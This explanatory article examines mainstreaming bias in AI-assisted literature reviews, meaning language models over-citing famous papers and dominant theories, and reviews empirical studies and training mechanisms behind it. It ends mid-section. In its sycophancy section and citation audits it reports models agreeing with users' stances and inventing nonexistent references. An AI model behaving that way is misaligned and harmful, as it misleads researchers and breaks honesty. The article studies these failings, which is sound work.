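# Mainstreaming bias in AI-generated literature reviews

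## What is mainstreaming bias in an AI-written literature review?

A literature review is an account of what earlier research has found on a question. Most scientific papers open with a short one, and some reviews are papers of their own. The strictest kind is the systematic review, which *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) defines as one that uses "explicit, systematic methods to collate and synthesise findings" on a clearly formulated question. Doctors, policy makers and other researchers rely on reviews because nobody can read everything. Many researchers now use large language models for part of the work of producing a review. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text.

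Mainstreaming bias is a model's tendency to over-represent dominant theories, authorities and positions relative to what the review question calls for. The term comes from *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), by Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, who compared several AI-assisted reviews of research on food systems. They attribute the tendency to the "statistical nature" of language models. The definition above leaves the cause open because a search engine's ranking, a paywall or the user's own prompt could also skew a review.

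### The stages of a review

Four stages determine which papers a reader of the review will hear about.

- **Searching** collects papers that might be relevant, usually by running keywords through a database. The result is the candidate set: the papers from which the reviewer will choose the references.
- **Screening** checks each candidate against fixed criteria, such as topic, language and type of study, and discards those that fail.
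- **Selecting** picks out the papers that deserve space, on grounds of quality and importance.
- **Writing** gives one paper a paragraph, another a place in a list, and a third nothing.

In *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026) narrowed 1,589 records to 34 papers, about 2%, for their own survey.

A language model can work at any of the four stages. In searching, it typically turns a plain request into a database query. LitChat, one of the systems in the survey by Adamidi and colleagues, writes queries of keywords joined by AND and OR and runs them in databases such as Scopus. In screening, the model compares each title and abstract with the criteria and labels the paper "include" or "exclude". In selecting, it rates the remaining papers for relevance, and in writing, it drafts the text. Many projects use a model for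 only some of these stages. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026), for example, uses ordinary keyword queries for the search and a model for screening and synthesis.

Some search tools rank papers by prestige as well as content. RefAI, for example, considers citation counts and journal impact alongside relevance. Other prestige signals include an author's reputation and affiliation. RefAI's builders designed its ranking to favour well-cited work, so it would do so regardless of any bias in its language model.

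### Answering from memory and answering from documents

If you ask a chatbot with no search tool for ten papers on a topic, it answers from parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in the model's parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). With retrieval, software first fetches documents from an index or the web and gives them to the model to read.

Studies of AI and citations do not always distinguish recalling references from searching for them. Chelli and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard to reproduce the reference lists of systematic reviews on shoulder-tendon problems, and scored the answers with precision and recall, the usual measures for search engines. But as Adamidi and colleagues point out, no search took place. The scores therefore measure how much a model's memory overlapped with a real list, not how well it searches.

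The most independent systems are deep research agents. In these, a model issues its own searches, chooses what to read, decides when to stop and writes a cited report. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces such an agent to three tools: search the web, fetch a page, stop. Given a question q, each search returns the top k results as titles, addresses and short snippets. The agent fetches some of those pages, adds them to a pool of evidence D, and finally writes the report r:

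r = f(q, D)

where f is the language model. A paper that ranks below k in every search never comes up at all, and one with an unpromising title or snippet may never get opened. Parametric knowledge still plays a part here, because the same model writes the queries.

### The papers nobody judged

When a relevant paper never enters the candidate set, nobody judges it. Lahlou and colleagues call this the bias of ignorance, or ignorance bias.

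Mainstreaming bias is harder to detect than a mistake made during screening. Flemyng and colleagues (2025), in a position statement for Cochrane and three other organisations that publish evidence syntheses, cite an estimate that a single person screening abstracts has a 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. That risk can at least be estimated, and a second screener can catch mistakes by checking the same abstracts. The PRISMA checklist also asks authors to cite studies that seemed to qualify and explain why they excluded them. Neither check covers a paper that was never among those screened. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, warns that such a gap "propagates silently" into later work, including the author's replies to peer reviewers.

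Human reviewers also miss papers. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) lists poor keywords, neglect of unpublished reports, searches in a single language, and citing only studies that support one's own position. Gaps in a review amount to mainstreaming bias only when the missing papers are disproportionately obscure or dissenting. A search that lost papers purely at random would make the review less complete without biasing it.

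### Real references, lopsided selection

An AI-written literature review can have mainstreaming bias even when every citation in it is real and correct. The bias is separate from the best-known fault of AI-written references, which is that some of them do not exist.

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models without search tools, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, for references in four fields and checked 69,557 of these references against three databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4% and 56.8% had no close match. A looser matching rule, which accepts garbled versions of real papers, lowers the range to 9.3% to 23.8%. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and about 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in those fields. Between 77% and 92% of confirmed references were free to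 read online, compared with roughly 50 to 55% of the literature.

The two faults did not increase together. GPT-5-mini had the lowest share of unmatched references, but its real references had a median of 1,036 citations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest share of unmatched references and a median of only 362 citations. A plausible explanation is that famous papers are easier to remember correctly, so a model that mostly cites them makes fewer mistakes. All ten models were well behind the leading ones of December 2026, and the rates may since have changed. Whatever the rates, software that only checks that every reference exists will pass a review that cites nothing but classics. For the same reason, *AI for Auto-Research* lists citation accuracy and coverage completeness as separate qualities of a review.

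### Unpopular and unread

Work outside the mainstream can be minority work, which defends a position that most of its field rejects or ignores, or less-known work, which has few citations or readers, whatever position it takes.

Jørgensen's 2012 "arenas of development" theory is an example of minority work. It explains how systems such as food production change through conflict, negotiation and learning among the parties involved. In the field's dominant theory, the Multi-Level Perspective, innovations grow in protected niches before they alter the wider system. Lahlou knew of Jørgensen's theory and kept it from his co-authors to see whether an AI-assisted search that started from the mainstream would find it, but the search did not.

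Gregor Mendel's papers on heredity are the classic example of less-known work. So few people noticed them that he declined to publish his later results.

Citation counts can show whether a model neglects less-known papers, but they are a poor test of whether it neglects minority views, because a notorious dissenter may have thousands of citations, many of them hostile. A model that cites dozens of obscure papers, all supporting the consensus, would do well on an audit of citation counts and still leave the reader unaware that anyone disagrees.

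### The Matthew effect

Scientists favoured the already famous long before language models existed. In *The Matthew Effect in Science*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1968) drew on his colleague Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly said that when a famous scientist and an unknown one write a paper together, or make the same discovery separately, the famous one gets most of the credit. Merton named the pattern after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given". He thought the laureates were believable witnesses because they benefited from the pattern themselves.

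Merton then discussed how scientists choose what to read, which bears more directly on reviews than credit does. A chemist of the time read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. Readers who have to be this selective look for cues, such as the author's name. In a study by the American Psychological Association, the name accounted for 15 to 23% of psychologists' choices of what to read. Merton saw some sense in this, because eminent scientists have often done important work before, so people read their papers carefully and get more out of them. But he also saw that names can mislead readers. When Lord Rayleigh's name was missing from one of his manuscripts, a committee rejected it as the work of a crank, then discovered its merits after learning who had written it.

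Applied to papers instead of people, the Matthew effect is the tendency of well-cited work to attract more citations because it is already well cited. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), a study of the papers that language models recommend, uses the term in this sense. Citation counts alone cannot show whether the effect is present, because an excellent paper may also keep attracting citations purely on its merits.

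### How small preferences add up

A mild preference at each stage can become a strong one by the end. Take an invented example. A well-known paper has a 0.9 probability of getting through each of the four stages, and an equally relevant but less-known paper has a probability of 0.6. If the stages act independently, the probabilities multiply:

| After | Well-known paper | Less-known paper | Ratio |
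|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| Screening | 0.81 | 0.36 | 2.3 |
| Selecting | 0.73 | 0.22 | 3.4 |
| Writing | 0.66 | 0.13 | 5.1 |

If there are 100 relevant well-known papers and 100 relevant less-known ones, the review will cite about 66 of the first group and 13 of the second. Less-known papers make up half of the relevant papers but only about a sixth of the references, even though no single stage favours well-known papers by more than three to two. Someone who tested only the screening step would find a modest preference and might reasonably decide that it hardly mattered.

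The result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. With 0.8 in place of 0.6, the less-known paper reaches the final text with a probability of 0.41, and the ratio is only 1.6. Real stages also may not act independently. For example, a screener who reads closely for content may offset some of the search engine's bias.

### Over-represented compared with what?

To say that a review over-represents famous papers, researchers need some idea of how many it should include. They can choose from four comparisons.

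The most convenient baseline is a human author's reference list on the same topic. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reports that Algaba and colleagues (2025) found that models strongly favour highly cited work when they generate reference lists, which reinforces the human habit. It also reports that biases of gender, ethnicity and country are weaker in models' output than in actual citation patterns, or even slightly corrected. The drawback of this baseline is that human lists already contain the Matthew effect. A model that reproduced the effect exactly would therefore appear unbiased, while finding a good but neglected paper would lower its score.

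The chance baseline is the result expected from picking the same number of papers at random from the same candidates. Comparing the model's selection with this baseline separates the effect of the model's choices from the effect of the search, so the comparison cannot detect ignorance bias. If the candidate set contains only famous papers, a random draw will be just as famous as the model's selection. A difference from the baseline is not always a fault, since well-cited papers may on average be more useful to the review.

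Expert judgement comes closest to the definition, because an expert can say what the question calls for. But experts disagree with each other. Two researchers on Lahlou and colleagues' team independently rated the same 280 papers for relevance, and their agreement was 0.31 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model's choices may therefore differ from one expert's no more than a second expert's would.

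The remaining comparison is with the whole relevant literature, which Naser used for his citation figures. This includes papers that a search would miss, but someone has to decide which papers count as relevant, and the typical paper in a field may not be what the user wanted. Naser's prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references. Such papers have more citations than average almost by definition, so part of the gap he measured comes from the models following the prompts.

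The same list can be biased towards famous papers by one of the four standards and away from them by another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that seldom-cited papers make up 70% of the relevant literature, 50% of the candidate set, 25% of the references in human reviews and 30% of the references in a model's review. Compared with the literature, the model's review is heavily biased towards famous papers. The bias is milder compared with a random draw from the candidate set, and compared with human reviews the model slightly favours seldom-cited papers. An expert might think seldom-cited papers should make up 45% of the references, or 20% if the consensus rests on the best evidence and deserves most of the space.

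## Why would a language model favour established work?

Lahlou and colleagues attribute mainstreaming to the statistical nature of language models, but they did not test that explanation, and it could cover several mechanisms. A model may retain information about famous work better than about obscure work. It may be able to describe a rival theory and still give the more probable answer. Its training may have rewarded text that sounds familiar, or answers that agree with the user. Or the neglected work may never have been in the training text. Most of the experiments on these mechanisms used trivia questions, poems or lists of US states, so applying them to literature reviews usually requires an extra inference.

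### Papers that the training text rarely mentions

Some subjects come up constantly in training text, but most rarely do. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes this distribution as a steep power law. The "long tail" consists of the many facts that appear only a few times.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's recall of a fact varies with the number of relevant training documents. For each trivia question, they counted the documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

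People who could see the background text did best on questions about the rarest facts, while models did worst on them, so the questions themselves are probably not harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, once on a full collection of web text and once after deleting the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped most on the questions that had lost the most documents. This is good evidence that seeing a fact more often in training causes a model to recall it better.

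Newer models store far more facts than older ones. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and separated what a model has stored from what it can produce when asked. To test storage, they showed the model the original passage up to the missing fact and asked it to complete the passage. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, Gemini 3 Pro could reliably produce 84.6% of its stored facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and only 63.3% from the least-visited fifth. Reasoning before answering narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

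A user might therefore ask a recent model for the main theories in a field and get a list that omits a neglected theory, even though the model can describe that theory well once someone names it. But a paper with five citations is less prominent than even a seldom-visited Wikipedia page, and a model may not have stored such a paper at all.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Among the real papers, the more citations a paper had, the more closely the model's version resembled the true reference. The correlation between this resemblance and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. According to a fitted curve, the model starts to shift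 from inventing details to remembering them at about 90 citations. Near-perfect references began at 1,248 citations, although that figure is the citation count of one paper in a small sample.

In references, titles and first authors became more accurate from fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names began to improve only at around 1,000 citations. Accuracy on the year of publication was unrelated to citation count. Niimi attributes these differences to titles and lead authors appearing in many kinds of text, whereas the other details rarely appear outside reference lists.

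GPT-4.1 chose which papers to name, so the study can measure how accurately the model recalls those papers, but not how many relevant ones it left out. Niimi could not inspect the training text, so citation count is only a proxy for how often a paper appears in it.

### When a model remembers only one side

Frequency explains the neglect of less-known work more easily than the neglect of minority views, which may be widely discussed. But even on a famous topic, one side of a disagreement can get little text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,094 questions to which published sources give conflicting answers. Mother Teresa's date of birth, for example, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910.

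One study asked 32 language models, without search tools, questions with more than one documented answer. Each model was told to state every value it remembered if reputable sources disagreed. The best model, Kimi K3, gave all the documented answers to 52.4% of questions and only some of them to 45.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol gave all of them to 45.0%. Both models nearly always gave at least one documented answer, but they very often left out another.

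Pan and colleagues then counted the documents supporting each account in a public collection of web text. When support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale, the share of complete answers was 15 points higher. Greater support for the more common account was associated with a 14-point increase in one-sided answers. If the same holds for theories, helping a model recall the dissent will take more writing about the dissent itself, not more discussion of the dominant theory.

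These are correlations, and the collection only approximates any one model's training data. Dates and prices are also not much like theories. The two sides of a scientific dispute cite and criticise each other, which may make a model more likely to produce both. Thirty of the 32 models gave both of the usual estimates for the death toll of the 1918 flu, which is widely discussed as uncertain, while none gave both reported dollar prices of the Freedom 251, a cheap smartphone.

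Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 points, but it made some very small models' answers less complete. Without reasoning, Qwen3.5-2B gave Frederick Douglass's birth year as 1818 and added that some sources suggest 1817. With reasoning, it called 1818 the generally accepted year and left out 1817.

### One question, one answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a separate decoding rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 favours likely tokens even more.

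Suppose a dominant framework gets 70% of the discussion in the training text and its rival gets 30%, and the model has learned these shares exactly. When asked for the framework that best explains some change, the model will name the dominant one 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. With greedy decoding, it will name the dominant one every time, even though it learned the rival's share correctly.

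In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) place the cause earlier, in next-token training, which they say smooths over outliers. That seems to be the wrong step. Next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, so a model that learned them perfectly would still name the rival 30% of the time if the sampling were left unadjusted. Something else, such as a low temperature or a later stage of training, must make it over-represent the leader.

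Language models tend to concentrate on a few answers. According to the LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity 2*, Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday, and four cities make up 75% of Gemma 3's answers when it is asked to name a city. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, found that models asked to name a US state kept returning to California and Texas. But when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for states with their probabilities, its figures closely matched how often each state appears in a public collection of training text. The model had roughly kept the original frequencies, but they didn't show when it was asked for a single answer.

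A literature review rarely needs a single answer, and a list of ten theories has room for both the leading theory and its rival. The effect should be strongest where there is only one place to fill, such as the framework that organises the review, the definition in its first paragraph or the first search query. Because a model bases each new token on the text so far, an early choice of framework could also shape everything after it. This follows from how the models work, but the results for weekdays and states cannot show how large the effect is in a review.

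Some evidence also suggests that decoding plays only a small part. Pan and colleagues ran four open models at temperatures of 0 and 1, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point, so the added randomness did not restore the missing accounts.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. Developers usually then train it on people's preferences, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters judge the model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their judgements. The developers then adjust the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

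Zhang and colleagues argue that raters have a typicality bias, a systematic preference for typical text. Psychologists had already found that people like things they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. To test for this bias, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and measured how typical each answer was by the probability a base model gave it. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality raised the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42% or 47%, depending on the base model.

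In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more typical one in roughly 54 to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because most of those datasets had no separate correctness rating to control for, and in one GPT-4 supplied the judgements.

#### How a small preference changes the shares

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Write π_ref(y) for the probability that the base model gives to an answer y. If raters reward typicality as well as quality, the reward is

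r(y) = quality(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

where α is the strength of the typicality bias. Training looks for new probabilities π that maximise

average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The KL term measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(π/π_ref), and β sets how heavily the movement counts against the model. At the best possible π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must be the same for every answer. Solving for π gives

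π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". Putting in the reward from above turns the typicality bonus into an extra power of π_ref:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(y)/β)

Any positive α makes the exponent larger than 1, which increases the share of whatever was already common. If two theories of equal quality have shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the shares gives 0.49 and 0.09, and dividing each by their sum, 0.58, gives 0.845 and 0.155. The less common theory has lost almost half of its share, although the raters thought it just as good. In this case, preference training has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 0.5, except that the change is built into the model.

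| α/β | Dominant theory | Rival theory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no typicality bias) | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.219 |
| 1 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.927 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.006 |

To make up for the loss and keep its original 30%, the rival needs a quality advantage of α · log(7/3), or about 0.85α.

The measured values of α, 0.57 and 0.65, show that the bias exists and in which direction, but we cannot put them into the formula to calculate how much of its share a minority theory would lose. Zhang and colleagues estimated them from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, and β differs from one training run to another.

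#### Does typicality bias explain the narrowing?

The calculation equates an answer's probability with its theory's share of the discussion, but the probability also depends on wording. A dissenting argument in smooth, conventional prose may look more typical to a base model than an oddly worded mainstream one, so the raters may have been rewarding familiar style rather than familiar ideas. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gives this explanation some support, because it found that reward models' scores correlate with the styles of particular language models. Testing whether raters penalise unfamiliar positions would require holding style constant and varying only the position.

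The timing also fits the theory poorly. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from an open model, Tulu 3 70B, at successive stages of its training. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after fine-tuning on example answers, and 10.8% after preference training. So about 25 of the 35 points were lost before preference training began. Fine-tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's answers can end up less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and the data.

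Other researchers blame the training objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward is enough to concentrate a model's answers, and that the penalty for leaving the base model only limits this. If one theory earned a reward of 1.00 and another 0.99, a model trained purely for the highest average would always give the first. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that the penalty does little to prevent this in common settings, such as when it is weak. On these accounts, unbiased raters would not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues accept that such causes exist and argue that typicality bias makes their effects worse.

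Their theory predicts that asking for several answers with probabilities should recover more of the base model's variety than asking for a plain list. It did in their own experiments, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found mixed results on simple questions with many valid answers. When asked for up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid ones without probabilities and 87.2% with them. Llama 8B did very slightly better with probabilities.

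### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that preference training can produce it if raters favour answers that affirm the user's stance, because the learned reward will then favour agreement. Raters do seem to favour such answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which collects published evidence on the flaws of reward models, reports that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which answer people prefer.

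The formula from the last section shows why a tendency to agree with the user could work for or against the mainstream. If any answer that agrees with the user gets a bonus equal to β, its probability is multiplied by about 2.7 before rescaling. With the same starting shares of 70% and 30% and no typicality bias, a user who leans towards the dominant theory will get it 86% of the time, and a user who leans towards the rival will get the rival 54% of the time. The size of the bonus is invented, but any positive bonus would shift answers towards the user's view.

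Sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, would cause mainstreaming bias mainly when users ask mainstream questions, which they may do without noticing. For example, someone who asks how "niche innovations" change food systems is already using the vocabulary of the Multi-Level Perspective, an established framework, and a sycophantic model will probably answer in the same terms.

Lahlou and colleagues describe a similar effect they call "digital sycophancy". They gave one model the same prompt with two different selections of papers. The model wrote a mainstream, politically neutral review from the papers it had selected itself. It wrote a critical review that paid attention to power when given the researchers' selection, which included more work from outside the dominant Western research community. The researchers had asked for neither approach, and refining the prompts widened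 the difference. But a faithful summary of critical papers will also be critical, so the initial difference could arise without sycophancy. A cleaner test would keep the papers fixed and change only the user's stated opinion.

Training a model to sound balanced could also soften dissent, by turning a sharp objection into a mild remark about differing views. Lahlou and colleagues partly blame "political correctness" for the lack of critical perspective in their AI-written reviews. This is conjecture, because they compared finished reviews, not models with and without such training. Training for balance could even help minority work, since a model trained to present both sides evenly might give half the space to a theory that accounts for 30% of the discussion.

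### What the training text leaves out

Some work may be missing from a model's memory because it appeared rarely or never in the training text. Developers commonly discard web pages that score low on a quality filter. Pan and colleagues built their test from pages that a standard filter rejects, because these contain rare facts that the filter would remove. They did not train models with and without the filter, so the size of the loss is unknown.

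Adding more sources may not fill the gaps. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions in five large text collections, including Wikipedia and several independent samples of the web. The rank correlations between the collections were between 0.87 and 0.97, so a fact that was scarce in one was usually scarce in the others. But the collections were wholly or mainly in English, so the comparison does not show whether text in other languages would have helped.

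Sourati and colleagues argue that training text over-represents dominant languages and cultures, and that models' output therefore leans towards the views of English-speaking and wealthier populations. Much of the research they review concerns opinions and writing style. Research published only in Spanish or Chinese is probably underrepresented in AI-generated reviews as well, but that is an extrapolation.

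The evidence about paywalls, books and older work is similarly indirect. In Naser's audit, the real papers that models named were free to read more often than the literature as a whole. This could be because paywalled articles seldom reached the training text, or because the models mostly named famous papers, which may be more likely to have a free copy somewhere.

A paywalled paper's title and abstract are often public, as are other people's accounts of it, so a model may be able to name the paper without having learned its argument. This could be a particular problem for minority work. If a dissenting book exists only in print and its critics published in open journals, the model will have learned the book's theory mostly from people who reject it. A search tool could correct the model's account only if its index includes the book.

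## Which papers do models name from memory?

If a model remembers famous papers better than obscure ones, its reference lists should contain more famous papers than the lists people write. Researchers can test this by asking a model without search tools for references and looking up how often each paper has been cited. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*

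### GPT-4o's references for 10,000 papers

Algaba and colleagues randomly selected 10,000 papers published in well-ranked journals between 1999 and 2021. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many references as the paper had, 274,951 in total. They asked only for "relevant" references, not influential ones, so the prompt did not favour classics.

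A reference counted as real if SciSciNet, a database of more than 130 million papers, contained a paper with a nearly identical title and roughly matching authors. About 43% of the references passed. In a hand check of 100 references, all 42 matches were correct, but five of the 58 rejected references were also real, so the true share is probably a little higher.

In all 19 fields, GPT-4o's matched references had a higher median citation count than the references in the papers' human-written lists. About 90% of the matched references were among the 10% most cited papers of their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the human-written lists. Those lists already favor highly cited papers (the Matthew effect), and GPT-4o's references favored them even more.

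Age does not explain the gap, because the rankings compare each paper with others from the same year, and the matched references had the same median publication year as the human ones. The matched references included slightly more books, which tend to be cited more than articles, but even the matched journal articles had citation counts similar to those of the books in the human lists.

GPT-4o also favoured prestigious journals. *Cell*, *JAMA* and *Circulation* were among the ten most common journals in its matched references but not among the ten most common in the human lists. The reverse was true of *PLOS ONE* and *Applied Physics Letters*.

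### Did the obscure references just get garbled?

More than half of GPT-4o's references had no match, so their citation counts couldn't be looked up. This creates a selection problem. GPT-4o may have referred to obscure papers as often as people do but gotten their titles wrong. Those references would then drop out of the comparison, leaving mostly famous papers.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a human list has ten papers with 2,000, 900, 400, 200, 120, 80, 50, 30, 20 and 10 citations, for a median of 100. Suppose a model recalls the same ten papers but garbles the six least cited. The remaining four have a median of 650, which is 6.5 times as high, so the model appears biased toward highly cited papers even though it has no such bias.

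Algaba and colleagues controlled for this by shortening the human lists. If four of GPT-4o's references for a paper had a match, they compared those four with the four most cited references in the human list. In the example, the model's median would have to exceed 650, rather than 100, to count as evidence of a preference. GPT-4o's median was still higher overall, and the difference was statistically significant in 14 of the 19 fields.

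The exceptions were history, philosophy, geography, geology and medicine. Philosophy had only 15 papers in the sample, too few to detect much. Medicine was one of the largest fields, so a small sample can't explain its result, and garbling might account for the whole gap.

But the control is strict, because it assumes that every garbled reference was less cited than every reference that survived. A model will get some famous papers wrong and some obscure ones right, so an unbiased model would usually score below the shortened human list. GPT-4o could therefore still be biased in medicine, even though it did not beat that list there. The control also applies only to the median citation counts, so garbling may still explain some of the 60% in the top 1%.

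### A study that seems to disagree

*Who Gets Recommended?* asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the Chinese model GLM-4 for 50 papers in each of four areas of artificial intelligence, such as deep learning. Its abstract describes the recommended papers as more cited, but in its results they had fewer citations on average than the benchmark papers, and the study rejects the hypothesis that models favour highly cited work.

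The benchmark explains most of the disagreement. The researchers chose 50 "important" papers per area, partly by sorting papers by citation count. A model could strongly prefer famous papers and still fall short of a list of the most famous ones. The researchers also counted any recommended paper with fewer than 100 citations as false, which removed the obscure papers that would have shown how far the models' recommendations went beyond the classics. The result is therefore compatible with the models strongly preferring well-cited work, relative to the literature as a whole.

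### Have newer models changed?

GPT-4o was more than two years old by December 2026. Naser's 2026 audit of ten models includes several newer ones, and the real papers they named were also cited far more than a typical paper.

The median confirmed reference had 743 citations for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 3.5. Among their successors, the median rose to 1,036 for GPT-5-mini and fell to 362 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Model size made little difference. In the two pairs that differed mainly in size (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick), the larger model's median was lower, but by less than 10%. This small difference is consistent with the idea that larger models remember more obscure papers.

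Naser's audit is weaker evidence of a preference for well-known papers than the GPT-4o study, because Naser asked the models for influential work. The instruction to cite only papers they were confident existed probably favoured well-known papers too.

The figures may also reflect more than memory. In part of the experiment, models picked five papers from a list that Naser supplied. No match was found for 55.0% of the references models gave when asked for foundational papers, or for 74.1% when asked for recent ones. The share for the whole audit was 41.7%, lower than both, so the total probably includes papers picked from the supplied lists, nearly all of which would be real. If the citation medians include them too, they partly reflect Naser's choice of candidates. This would matter most for the two GPT-5 models, which gave only about half as many references as the others.

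More recent results are similar. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models fill in missing citations in papers on language processing. The models cited popular and older papers more than the human authors did. But Naser left out the largest models of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, and none of these results shows how the leading models of December 2026 behave.

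### Fewer self-citations, and different papers

GPT-4o's reference lists had a high average citation count, and they were also on topic and mostly not copied from the original papers. Algaba and colleagues compared the titles of its references with each paper's title and abstract, using software that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. The references scored about as high as the human ones, and much higher than references taken from another paper in the same field. Only 8.8% of the matched references appeared in the original paper's own list.

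The model proposed about 29% of the matched references for more than one of the 10,000 papers. This suggests that it favoured certain papers, although human authors also share references, and Algaba and colleagues give no equivalent figure for them.

GPT-4o cited the authors' own work less often than the authors did, even though the prompt included their names. This improves a review when the omitted self-citations are self-promotion. But other self-citations point to earlier steps in the same project, which may be highly relevant and little known to anyone else. A model that drops both kinds removes a human bias but also loses some lesser-known papers that a specialist would include.

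In *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) used the same 10,000 papers to test whether software could tell GPT-4o's reference lists from human ones. They turned each list into a network of papers linked by citations. In a real reference list, many papers cite one another, and a few are connected to most of the rest. For comparison, they made random lists by shuffling references among papers in the same field.

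They then trained a standard classifier to tell two kinds of list apart, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. They first gave it only the shape of the network, then only the meaning of the titles, expressed as long sequences of numbers called embeddings.

| Lists compared | Accuracy from network shape | Accuracy from titles |
|---|---|---|
| Human and GPT-4o | 61% | 83% |
| Human and random | 90% | 91% |
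| GPT-4o and random | 93% | 95% |

GPT-4o's reference lists were hard to distinguish from human ones by the pattern of links between references alone. Its references form the same kind of clusters, so a reader who checks whether they fit together would probably not notice anything odd. The lists were much easier to identify from their titles, and a more powerful classifier that used both titles and links was right about 93% of the time.

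Mobini and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its lists were again hard to tell from human ones by shape, but a classifier using their titles was about 77% accurate. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's lists was about 72% accurate on Claude's, so the two models' lists seem to differ from human ones in some of the same ways.

The nature of that difference is unknown. Mobini and colleagues suggest recency, prestige, or the balance between methods and theory, but did not test these. The embeddings may also have reflected title length. GPT-4o's matched references had shorter titles than the human ones, perhaps because short titles are easier to reproduce without mistakes. So the experiment shows that models name a recognisably different set of papers, but not that the missing ones are dissenting or neglected.

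### Gender, ethnicity and country

A preference for well-cited papers could also disadvantage groups of researchers whose work gets fewer citations. The evidence on this is mixed, partly because the studies use different comparisons.

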